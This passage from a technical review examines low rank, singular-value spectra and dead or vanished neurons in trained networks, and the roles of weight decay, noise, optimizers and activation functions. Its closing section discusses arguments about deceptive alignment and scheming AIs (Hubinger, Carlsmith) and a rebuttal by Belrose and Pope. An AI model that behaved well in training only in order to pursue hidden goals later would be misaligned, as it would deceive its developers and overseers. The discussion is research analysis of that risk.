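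*Cuttlefish* (2023) provides a more practical test on convolutional networks. It trains a network normally until the stable ranks of its layers stop changing, then replaces each matrix with a product of two thinner ones, using the measured stable ranks to set the rank of the product, and continues training. The table shows the resulting size and accuracy for two networks.

| Network and data | Parameters, ordinary | Parameters, factored | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, factored |
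|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.6 million | 14.7 million | 75.99% | 75.80% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 11.2 million | 0.96 million | 96.27% | 96.47% |

The ImageNet network needed more than half of its parameters, while the digit-recognition network needed less than a tenth. The low rank of networks trained on small image datasets is therefore a poor guide to the rank of networks trained on harder tasks. The networks also adapted to the lower rank during the rest of training, so these figures may overstate how much ordinary training had already compressed them.

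### A penalty designed to lower rank

The spectral weight decay of Andriianov and colleagues cut the effective rank of a 257-million-parameter language model by a factor of 2.17 and raised its loss by 1.10% compared with training without the penalty. Their experiments also suggest that ordinary training removes little rank.

The mean effective rank in this model can be at most 1,024, and random matrices of the same shapes would average about 890. A comparison of optimizers gives a way to estimate the rank without the penalty. In that comparison, Adam needed a penalty strength of 0.8 to lower the mean effective rank to about 300. If the same model was used, the weaker penalty of 0.7, which reduced the rank 2.17-fold, would have left it at 300 or more. The rank without the penalty would then have been at least 650 (2.17 × 300), so ordinary training would have removed at most about a quarter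 of the rank of a random start.

The compression results support the same conclusion. Storing an n × n matrix as two factors of rank r takes 2nr numbers instead of n², which saves space only if r is less than n/2. The 500-million-parameter model with ordinary decay could shrink by a factor of only 1.14, so apparently few of its matrices had rank far below n/2 after training.

Truncating each matrix to its effective rank preserved the model's quality, but quality fell quickly when the researchers truncated further. Effective rank was therefore a useful guide to how far they could compress a matrix, while stable rank gave no such threshold.

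They also tested whether a penalty on rank prevents memorization. They trained a network with 15 million parameters on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, 60% of which had random labels. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images was 45.7% without decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 63.6% with spectral decay. Strong pressure toward low rank can therefore stop a network from fitting noise, but ordinary decay did not provide that pressure here, even at a strength tuned for each level of label noise.

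### How early the shape settles

Weight decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect, so a pattern that appears much earlier probably has another cause.

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the singular values of GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA-style models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each singular value by the sum of all of them to remove differences in overall scale, then compared the shape of the spectrum at each step with its final shape.

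In the smallest model, the spectrum's shape was close to its final form by about step 1,000 of 20,400, while the weights were still far from their final values. The loss had fallen from about 10 to 4 by then and fell much more slowly afterwards. Weight decay cannot have caused this, because the model was trained with λ = 0. The spectra of the other models also settled long before their weights did. In the LLaMA-style models, trained with λ = 0.1, 1/(ηλ) was about 17,000 steps for the smaller model and 33,000 for the larger.

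Zhang and colleagues attribute the early settling to the growth of the weights. Once the weights are large, a step of the same size changes the proportions of a matrix's singular values less. They proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer whose weights grow throughout training. Decay limits that growth, so it should keep the spectrum changing for longer, and it did when they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with and without decay. The model with decay also reached a lower loss, but only after about 60,000 steps, when K was about 2.8.

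However, their measure of similarity is not very sensitive to rank, because it is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of singular values, which depends mostly on the largest ones. If the smaller half of a random square matrix's singular values were set to zero, the cosine between the new list and the original would still be about 0.95. A spectrum can therefore appear stable by this measure while its small singular values continue to change.

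This may explain why the OLMo 2 spectra still changed after 100 billion tokens. The overall shape can form within the first few thousand steps, while individual peaks, outliers and low-rank matrices develop much later. Weight decay is unlikely to cause the early shape, but it may cause the later changes.

### The random starting weights

If the starting weights determined the spectrum, trained matrices would keep a random bulk of singular values, and training would add outliers. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) derives such spectra for deep linear networks, where gradient descent adds a low-rank update that depends on the random starting matrix. In the measurements by Staats and colleagues, the attention-output matrices match the bulk well, and the query matrices match the outliers well.

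After long training runs, randomness left over from initialization cannot fully explain the random-looking bulk of singular values. In the released 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for example, weight decay has erased the starting values. Gradient noise can produce a new bulk, because a matrix whose weights receive only random gradients also has a random spectrum.

In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) model the squared singular values of weight matrices under SGD noise as particles that move randomly and repel one another. Their theory predicts a bulk with a long tail, which agreed with their experiments on transformers and simpler networks. Noise could therefore explain much of the shape of a trained spectrum without making the matrix low-rank. Noise that is independent across entries strengthens all directions, including weak ones, so it tends to keep the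 rank high.

*Sign Lock-In* (2026) found that weights tend to keep their random initial signs. A matrix with random signs usually has high rank, whatever the magnitudes of its entries, so this could be another reason trained matrices rarely lose much rank.

### Structure in the data

Data can make a weight matrix low rank even if training isn't biased toward simple solutions. The matrix's gradient is a sum of terms, one for each training token or image, and each term is the outer product of an error and the layer's input. If the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, the updates do too, and the singular values for those directions grow into outliers.

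The timing supports this explanation. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values in every type of matrix already overlapped with the main directions of the inputs after 1,000 updates, which is too early for weight decay at ordinary settings to have caused the overlap. The overlap later disappeared in the attention-output matrices and grew in the query, key and value matrices. In the feed-forward layers, the directions with the smallest singular values began to align with the inputs only late in training.

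A better test changes the data but keeps the architecture and training method the same. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones. A simple fully connected network fitted both sets perfectly, but its inner layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. A convolutional network and an LSTM gave similar results. The difference in rank must therefore come from structure in the labels.

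The same work also tested trained image, speech and language networks with half of each matrix's singular values removed. Keeping the top half gave nearly the same loss as the full network, whereas keeping the bottom half did not. The test excluded the final layer.

The dataset may matter less for language models. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes spectral patterns that recur across GPT-2-style models of different sizes, trained on different languages and text collections. These patterns could come from statistics common to all languages, or from the shared architecture or optimizer.

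### Features without aligned weights

A network's features, the activations inside it, can be low-rank even when its weights are not. Suppose every input to a layer lies in a two-dimensional plane. The parts of the weight matrix that act on directions perpendicular to that plane don't affect the output, so they receive no gradient. Without weight decay, they keep their initial values, and the matrix can stay close to full rank.

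Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, studied this in networks that predict numbers, such as a car's speed and steering angle from a camera image. In the layers near the output, the features often collapsed to one dimension per predicted number. When a network predicted four closely related measurements of the same computer program, the features collapsed to only about one dimension, so they had adapted to the structure of the task.

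Weight decay determined whether the weights aligned with the features. When decay was too weak, the features could collapse without this alignment. A ResNet-18 trained on the driving images, however, showed neither collapse nor alignment with λ at or below 0.0005, although its loss was low. With λ = 0.005, it showed both, and its weight matrices had a lower stable rank. In another experiment, too much decay produced aligned, low-rank layers, but the network predicted poorly.

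Much of the weight decay in the ResNet-18 experiment was stronger than in a typical language model run. Including the speed-up from momentum, K would have been about 39 for λ = 0.005 and 3.9 for λ = 0.0005 if the learning rate had stayed at its initial value. The actual values were lower because the learning rate fell in steps. The best K for a compute-optimal language model is about 2.

### Small starting weights

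Even gradient descent without noise or decay can favor low rank for a time if the weights start small. In the two-weight network with u = w, the product p grows toward a signal s according to

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

While p is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, so strong signals grow much faster than weak ones. The table shows how long the product takes to reach half its final value, in units of 1/η steps.

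| Starting size of each weight | Signal of 1 | Signal of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With the smaller start, a network spends a long time using only the strong signal, so stopping early would leave a low-rank solution. With the larger start, it learns both signals at almost the same time. In both cases it eventually learns the weak signal, whereas weight decay can remove that signal permanently.

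This mechanism works without weight decay, so it could contribute to the early changes in spectra. However, the usual theory assumes that the weights start near zero or that neighboring layers start with matching singular directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found no such match at the start of training in its image, speech and language networks. A weak match soon appeared in the strongest directions, then faded.

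The theory also predicts that the effective rank will rise again after the strong directions have grown, as the network learns the weaker ones, which take longer, but in these networks it generally kept falling. Gradient descent learns strong signals faster, which may help explain the first outliers but does not account for the rest of training.

### Depth

Multiplying more matrices together strengthens this preference. If L balanced layers each contribute a factor of the same size, a singular value s of their product grows at a rate proportional to s^(2 − 2/L). If the gradient with respect to the product is equally strong along two singular directions, a singular value ten times larger than the other grows equally fast with one layer, 10 times as fast with two and about 22 times as fast with three. Deeper networks should therefore develop more unequal spectra.

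Transformers differ from this model because the residual connections around each layer make the growth of its weights depend much less on the size of other layers' weights. The effect of depth should then come mainly from the few matrices within each attention or feed-forward block, and adding blocks does not increase the number of matrices in each one.

The OLMo 2 models are consistent with total depth having a weak effect on the singular values. Borodin and colleagues compared the models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which have 16, 32 and 40 layers. In all three, stable rank and the largest singular value varied in similar ways from the first layer to the last. But the models also differ in width and amount of training text, which could hide an effect of depth. A clean test would change the number of layers and keep the width and data the same.

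### The optimizer

Comparing Muon with Adam tests how much the spectrum depends on the optimizer. An ordinary gradient has a few large singular values and many small ones. Muon makes them approximately equal before updating the weights, so weak directions grow about as fast as strong ones. If the optimizer shapes the spectrum, Muon should leave the weights with a higher rank than Adam does.

Most comparisons associate Muon with higher stable or effective rank. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), the effective rank of the feed-forward matrices in a 160-million-parameter language model rose during training with Muon. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, attention matrices trained with Muon had higher stable rank. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) trained three architectures to classify three-dimensional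 shapes and found that both stable and effective rank were higher with Muon in most layers.

*Muonᵖ* (2026) more directly isolates how the update affects the rank of the trained weights. It raises the update's singular values to a power p, which makes them less uniform than in Muon. The weights' effective rank then fell much more sharply than with Muon, especially early in training.

Weight decay does not explain the difference between optimizers. Andriianov and colleagues trained language models with several optimizers, all using the same ordinary weight decay of 0.1. Muon and SOAP, which also takes each matrix's structure into account, produced matrices with higher effective rank than the other optimizers did. K may still have differed between the optimizers, but the higher rank fits the way Muon constructs its updates, and the *Muonᵖ* result supports that explanation.

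An optimizer's effect on rank also depends on the data. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon. AdamW caused no such collapse in a vision transformer with a matching architecture and training budget, trained on CIFAR-10. Muon reached the lower loss on language, while AdamW did better on images. The results show that a higher rank is not always useful.

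Other optimizers also lead to very different spectra, so the task alone does not determine the spectrum. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with several memory-saving methods in models of 60 to 350 million parameters. The largest singular value was about 4 to 7 with ordinary training and about 3 with GaLore, which restricts updates to a few directions at a time. With Fira, which restores part of the update that GaLore leaves out, it peaked at about 30 in the 130-million-parameter model and about 40 in the largest model. Methods could produce very different weights even when their perplexity was close.

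The choice of optimizer also affects how much reducing rank raises the loss. When Andriianov and colleagues added their spectral penalty to Muon, the loss rose steeply as the rank fell. The trade-off between loss and rank was better with Adam.

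## Inactive neurons in large models and what causes them

A layer can lose many neurons without its weight matrix losing rank. In a feed-forward layer with 2,048 inputs and 5,632 neurons, the incoming weight matrix has a rank of at most 2,048, so more than half of the neurons could disappear without lowering it. The spectrum of a weight matrix is therefore a poor measure of how many neurons a network uses. Counting inactive neurons is more direct, but published counts measure three different things.

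A vanished neuron has incoming and outgoing weights close to zero. A dead neuron never activates on a large test set, whatever the size of its weights. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive on a given input. If each neuron in a layer responds to a different 10% of inputs, activation sparsity averages 90% but no neuron is dead. A ReLU neuron whose weights have shrunk to a millionth has vanished, but it still outputs tiny positive numbers on many inputs, so it counts as active if only zero outputs are counted as inactive.

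Symmetry-driven collapse directly predicts only vanished neurons. Most measurements in language models are of dead neurons or activation sparsity, which can have other causes.

### How a dead neuron can become a vanished one

Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, one always between 1 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. If its incoming weights are −3 and 2, the weighted sum is never above −1, so the neuron is dead (it outputs zero on every input) even though its weights are large.

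A dead ReLU neuron receives no gradient. ReLU is flat below zero, so small changes to the incoming weights have no effect on the output. The gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. Weight decay still shrinks all of these weights. If the accumulated decay K over the rest of the run is 2.4, the incoming weights end at about −0.27 and 0.18. If K is 40, they end very close to zero. Shrinking both weights by the same factor does not change the sign of the weighted sum, so the neuron stays dead unless its inputs change.

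Small weights can therefore be a consequence of a neuron's death. To find out which came first, researchers need checkpoints from during training.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports measurements of idle weights that shrank this far. In OLMoE, a language model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens, 251 input vectors had shrunk almost to zero, and none of their tokens occurred in a large sample of the training text. All but one had norms of about 3 trillionths, which matches the run's accumulated decay of 26 to 27.

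Gradient noise can also kill neurons without shrinking all their weights. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) analyzes small networks trained on purely random labels. In one example with 2k hidden neurons, every hidden neuron stopped responding when the learning rate was 1 or more. At learning rates of 1/k or less, the hidden neurons kept responding, but the network's output fell to roughly zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a learning rate of only 0.001 killed all the hidden neurons.

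### Activation sparsity in language models

*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports activation sparsity in two models that use squared ReLU, which squares the output of a ReLU. Neither model's training objective rewarded sparsity. In the 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT, sparsity rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Random initial weights should give about 50%, since a neuron's weighted sum is then about equally likely to be positive or negative. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, sparsity averaged 92.7% and stayed above 91% in all 256 test batches.

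Gated layers can be just as sparse if the gate uses ReLU. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) both compare Llama-style models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with ReLU and with SiLU, the activation function in SwiGLU. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) combines squared-ReLU and SwiGLU neurons in one mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. The table shows the results without a sparsity penalty.

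| Model | Activation function | Values at exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Modded-NanoGPT (Zhu and colleagues) | Squared ReLU | 82% |
| Nemotron-H (Zhu and colleagues) | Squared ReLU | 92.7% |
| 1.5B model (Lomeli and colleagues) | ReLU gate | 94.8% |
| 1.5B model (Cetin and colleagues) | ReLU gate | 84% |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Squared ReLU | 85.7% |
| Mixture-of-experts model | SwiGLU | about 0.000001% |
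| 1.5B model (Lomeli and colleagues) | SiLU gate | 0.0002% |
| 1.5B model (Cetin and colleagues) | SiLU gate | 0% |

SiLU approaches zero for very negative inputs but almost never reaches it, so counting zeros misses neurons that contribute very little. In a separate SwiGLU model, *Partial Gating* reports that setting the smallest half of the values to zero raised the loss by only 0.004, while setting the smallest 80% to zero raised it by 0.07.

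Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, used a measure that works for both activation functions. They skipped the neurons with the smallest outputs and raised the cutoff until perplexity was 1% higher than that of the full model. They then tracked the share of neurons that remained active as models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters saw more data D:

ReLU: active share = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

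SiLU: active share = A₀ − c/D^α

Here A₀ is the limit for unlimited data, and b, c and α are fitted constants, with c and α positive. More data made the ReLU models sparser and the SiLU models less sparse. Accumulated weight decay grows with the length of a run for both kinds of model, so it cannot explain these opposite trends by itself.

For a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on nearly 800 billion tokens, the limit was 6.48% of neurons active, or 93.52% sparsity. The sparsity figure counts neurons with small nonzero outputs as inactive. This method found 61% fewer active neurons in a 0.8-billion-parameter model than counting all nonzero outputs did. If the same ratio held for the larger model, about 17% of its neurons would have nonzero outputs, close to the 16% that Cetin and colleagues found.

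The limits barely depended on model size. From the smallest to the largest of the five sizes, the active share rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) studied larger models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They kept only the largest activations and measured the highest sparsity at which a model retained 99% of its accuracy. Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, but the tolerable level varied considerably between tasks. A neuron that a model can skip on one task may therefore matter on another, so high activation sparsity is not evidence of collapse.

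### Dead neurons in released models

The highest counts of dead neurons come from OPT, an older family of ReLU models from Meta. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using more than 20 million tokens from sources including encyclopedia articles, code and legal text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of each network, and larger models generally had more of them.

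Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of these neurons may be active, but only very rarely. A neuron that responds to one token in 100 million has an 82% chance of not activating in a random sample of 20 million tokens. Their counts also don't show how many neurons had vanished.

Dead neurons seem to be much rarer in newer models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently low counts in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests that SiLU is the reason. Counts were higher in the first layers of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2.

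*Aurora* (2026) found an exception among open models trained with Muon. It counts a neuron as dead if the size of its activations and its leverage both fall below set thresholds. Leverage reflects how much a neuron's row adds to the directions a weight matrix covers. In Rnj-1, a model with 524,288 feed-forward neurons, many in the early layers were dead, but the share was below 0.1% in every layer after the tenth. In another model, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. Very short rows have low leverage, so some of these neurons may also have vanished.

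These counts do not give a single percentage for current gated models. Neurons with SiLU or similar activation functions rarely output exact zeros, so each study has to choose its own threshold for inactivity. The available evidence suggests that dead neurons are uncommon outside the early layers.

By contrast, in the ReLU-gated model that Lomeli and colleagues trained, a large fraction of the rows in the gate matrix had norms below a thousandth of the average. They report the learning rate as 0.003 in one place and as a peak of 0.0008 in another. With λ = 0.1 and about 47,000 steps, K would be about 7.1 at the higher rate, which would shrink an inactive neuron's row to 0.08% of its starting size. At the lower rate, K would be about 1.9 and the row would keep 15% of its starting size. Decay could therefore have produced norms this small only at the higher rate, and only if the neurons became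 inactive early in training.

The near-zero rows disappeared when the team used SiLU for most of training and ReLU only at the end. Weight decay was applied in both cases, so it was not enough by itself to drive the rows to near zero. Probably ReLU cut off these neurons' gradients and decay then shrank their weights.

### The activation function

The mixture-of-experts model gives the clearest comparison of activation functions because its squared-ReLU and SwiGLU neurons were trained in the same run on the same data. Only the squared-ReLU neurons produced many zeros. The two types also differ in layout, since only SwiGLU neurons have a gate, but the 1.5-billion-parameter models show the same contrast when only the gate's activation function changes.

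Lomeli and colleagues also showed that changing the activation function can quickly change sparsity. They trained a model with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of the steps. By the end, 79.9% of the gate values were zero. The learning rate during this phase was less than a sixtieth of its peak, so even with a peak of 0.003, decay would have shrunk an idle weight by only about 1%. Most of the zeros probably came from gate inputs that were already negative under SiLU.

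ReLU also makes inactivity harder to reverse, because a neuron that is inactive on every input gets no gradient. SiLU still passes some gradient for negative inputs, so the neuron can recover. This difference may help explain why ReLU models become sparser with more data and SiLU models do not.

### Early steps and explicit penalties

Cetin and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds the average absolute activation to the loss, to increase sparsity. Without the penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on each token. At the penalty strength they recommend, the average was 29, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. More than 30% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never activated during a training step of about a million tokens.

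Activation sparsity and the share of dead neurons settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps. The peak learning rate was 0.001 and λ was 0.1, so 1/(ηλ) was 10,000 steps. Because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 600 steps, K was about 0.07 at step 1,000, and an idle weight had shrunk by about 7%. Weight decay was therefore far too slow to cause the change. But the L1 penalty was active from the start, so this experiment does not show that neurons die equally early without one.

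By the end of the run, K was about 1.5. A neuron that died at step 1,000 and stayed dead would still have about a quarter of its weight. Many neurons in this model may therefore be dead even though their weights have not decayed to near zero.

Delaying the penalty prevented almost all neuron deaths, even though its final strength was 15 times the recommended value. The team trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then increased it over another 5,000. With this schedule, an average of 108 neurons were active per token. In another version, the team applied the usual penalty from the start but repeatedly moved the gate weights of dead neurons toward new random values. This also removed nearly all dead neurons, and the number active per token stayed at 29, so high activation sparsity did not require dead neurons.

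Large early steps could also kill neurons without a penalty. Suppose a ReLU neuron has 2,048 inputs of typical size 1, and each input includes a constant part of 0.1. If the initial weights have a typical size of 0.02, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 0.9. If twenty Adam steps of 0.001 all lowered the response to the constant part, the weighted sum would fall by about 4.1 on every input. The neuron would then respond to only about 3 inputs in a million. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 would remove only 0.2% of each weight over those twenty steps.

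This is an extreme case because all the steps point in the same direction. It shows that the optimizer can make a neuron inactive long before weight decay has much effect, but not how often this happens. An experiment could test this by training without an L1 penalty, varying only the early learning rate, and counting dead neurons.

### Specialized neurons

Voita and colleagues attribute the sparsity of OPT's early layers to specialization. These layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as individual words, and a large model has enough neurons for some to be dedicated to a single pattern. In the 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 neurons responded almost exclusively to between one and five tokens, often variants of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Later layers represent more complex concepts, which are too numerous for each to have its own neurons.

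A neuron can be rarely active because it is specialized and still be useful. If each batch contains a million tokens, a neuron that responds to one token in 100 million receives a gradient about once every 100 steps. By the earlier estimate for isolated gradients, this is frequent enough to keep its weights at a normal size under AdamW, as long as the gradients mostly point the same way.

Specialization explains the dead neurons in Rnj-1 less well. Nearly all of them were dead on all four datasets that *Aurora* tested, whereas a neuron specialized for one kind of text should activate on some datasets and not on others. They could still respond to patterns missing from all four, but it seems more likely that most are unused.

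### Weight decay in vision networks

The clearest evidence that weight decay causes inactivity comes from older convolutional networks, in which a filter plays the role of a neuron. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained networks with ReLU and batch normalization in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They counted a filter as inactive if the learned scale that multiplies its normalized output was below 0.001. Setting these filters' outputs to zero did not affect the test error.

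In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 using Adam, an L2 penalty of 0.0001 left 70% of the filters inactive, compared with none when there was no penalty. Weight decay applied separately from the gradient, as in AdamW, left 40% inactive at the same strength. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where L2 left 47% of the filters inactive and separate decay left 3%. The SGD networks with the lowest test errors had no inactive filters.

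Mehta and colleagues attribute these results to selective filters that respond to only a few images. Such filters rarely receive gradients, but the penalty, which Adam magnifies, acts on them at every step. When they used AMSGrad, a version of Adam with a longer memory of past gradient sizes, the inactive share on CIFAR-100 fell from 47% to 13%. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, reduced the share only to 41%, so the flat part of ReLU was not the main cause in these networks.

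With the same number of training steps on CIFAR-100, increasing the batch size from 20 to 160 also reduced the share of inactive neurons from 57% to 29%. Larger batches are more likely to contain an image that activates a selective filter, but they also have less gradient noise, so either could explain the drop.

The next table shows how the effect changed with the dataset. All these networks used Adam with an L2 penalty of 0.0001.

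| Network | Data | Batch size | Inactive filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 70% |
| Seven-layer network | Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 48% |
| Seven-layer network | ImageNet | 64 | 0.2% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 86% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 61% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 40 | 7% (292 of 4,224) |

The same weight decay that disabled most filters on small images had little effect on ImageNet. Decay seems to have mainly removed filters that the network did not need for the task. Narrower versions of the seven-layer network, which had less spare capacity, also had fewer inactive filters on CIFAR. At about a quarter of the usual width, the share of inactive filters fell from 70% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and from 46% to zero on CIFAR-100.

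### Gradient noise as a cause

Gradient noise can make a ReLU neuron inactive by pushing it into a region where it outputs zero on all inputs. The neuron's gradients are then zero on every batch, so the noise cannot push it back.

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) tested this explanation on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Training with only the noise part of the SGD gradient killed about as many neurons as ordinary SGD. Plain Gaussian noise killed far fewer, presumably because it kept changing the weights of dead neurons and could revive them. Adding Gaussian noise only to the weights of active neurons killed more.

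Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger L2 penalties also increased the number of dead neurons. This makes gradient noise a plausible cause in small vision networks. The experiments do not cover single-pass language model training, where large batches reduce the noise.

### Weight decay in a language model

Sager and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is the most direct test of decay in a language model. They kept almost all neurons in use under Adam with L2 regularization by matching each neuron's decay to its gradient. As a control, they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged. The share of nearly unused neurons then rose to about 31%, possibly because the adjustment added noise. The balance between gradient and decay therefore mattered more than the size of the gradient alone.

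The outgoing weights of the inactive neurons shrank before the incoming ones. If ReLU-style death had come first, both sets of weights would have lost their gradients at the same time, so this order suggests that weight decay itself made the neurons inactive. But this happened with L2 regularization, and very few neurons ended up nearly unused with AdamW.

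## What this means for arguments that training favours simple solutions

Vanished neurons, low-rank matrices and small weights are properties of a network's parameters, but arguments about simplicity usually concern what the network computes: whether it works on new data, whether it represents the world as other networks do, and what goals it pursues. Many of these arguments assume a simplicity pressure, meaning that training tends to produce the simpler of the solutions that fit the data equally well. Some of them depend on gradient noise or weight decay, but most do not.

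### Generalization and shared representations

A large network can fit its training data in many ways that fail on new data, yet training rarely finds them. To explain why, *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compares how often SGD reaches a particular function with how often randomly drawn weights compute it, counting only draws that fit the training data. The two probabilities were similar, which suggests that most of the preference for functions that generalize comes from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

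A single neuron can favour very simple rules before any training takes place. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if their weighted sum plus a constant is positive. There are 16 possible rules for the four input pairs, and two of them give the same output for every pair. If all 16 rules were equally likely, those two would come up 12.5% of the time. When the two weights and the constant are drawn from a standard normal distribution, those two rules come up 55% of the time, while the rule "yes only if both inputs are 1" comes up 1.5% of the time.

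Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models grow, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, even when one model processes images and another processes text. They give three reasons: fewer solutions can handle many tasks than can handle one, larger models are more likely to find a good solution, and deep networks favour simple fits. Weight decay can strengthen the preference for simple fits, but they argue that deep networks have this preference even without it.

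The theory of the entropic loss gives a version of this claim that does depend on gradient noise. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang proved that noise can lead deep linear networks of different sizes to matching representations, up to a rotation. But their result describes the equilibrium, which a network may not reach in a normal training run.

### Goals

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) uses simplicity to predict what goals an AI system will acquire. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because good behaviour helps it pursue some other goal later. During training it looks the same as a model that wants what its developers want, so the training data cannot determine which of the two appears, and the outcome depends on which solutions training favours.

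Hubinger considers whether training has high or low path dependence. If it is high, runs that differ early on can produce very different models. His evidence for this includes copies of the language model BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. If it is low, similar runs all converge on roughly the simplest solution. His evidence for this includes the work of Mingard and colleagues and grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later learns the general rule. He leans slightly toward low path dependence.

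Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deception because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a model with the intended goal has to represent that particular goal correctly. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his case, describes deceptive models as simpler but slower, since they also have to work out how to behave in training.

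Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses a related counting argument. Many different goals would motivate a model to behave well in training for strategic reasons, making it a schemer, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training should tend to produce one. A weaker version is only that there seem to be many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

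In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks will fail on new data. They give the example of a network that generalized after training on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems, even though almost every function that gives the right answers on those 992 is wrong on nearly all the rest. They also cite an experiment that rewarded an image classifier for failing on validation data. The classifier fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, although its weights were often close to those of networks that generalized well.

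This is a strong objection to treating all functions as equally likely. It doesn't rule out counting each function in proportion to the number of parameter settings that compute it, as Mingard and colleagues do. In the neuron example, that change raised the share of constant rules from 12.5% to 55%. But a weighted count could favor either kind of model, and apparently no one has done such a count for goals.

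Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, calling a goal simple only restates that it is likely. If it means resembling the functions that neural networks have been found to favour, they think the evidence points against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can succeed.

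The table shows where the pressure comes from in each argument.

| Claim | Main source of the pressure | Needs noise or decay? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks generalize because most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions | Architecture and starting weights | No |
| Large models converge on shared representations | Varied data, model size and a preference for simple fits | No, though decay could help |
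| Deep linear networks converge on matching representations | Entropic loss | Noise |
| Training selects a deceptive model because its goal can be simpler | An unspecified preference for short algorithms | Not necessarily |
| Training selects a schemer because more goals lead to scheming | The number of possible goals | No |
| Networks avoid sharp changes in behavior, so scheming is unlikely | Mainly the architecture | No |

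Weak collapse in language models therefore does not refute most of these arguments. Strong collapse in a small network supports a prediction about goals only if fewer or smaller weights also mean a simpler goal.

### Four kinds of simplicity

A network can become simpler by using fewer neurons, smaller weights or lower-rank matrices, or by computing a function with a shorter description. Each of these can change without the others.

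| Change | Neurons in use | Sum of squared weights | Rank | Description of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance two weights from (4, 1) to (2, 2) | Same | 17 to 8 | Same | Same |
| Merge two identical, balanced ReLU neurons that each contribute 2 units | 2 to 1 | 8 to 8 | Same | Same |
| Replace a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix with a random rank-one matrix of equal norm | Same | Same | 1,000 to 1 | Much longer |
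| Flip the sign of the weight that links a prediction to a choice | Same | Same | Same | About the same length, opposite choice |

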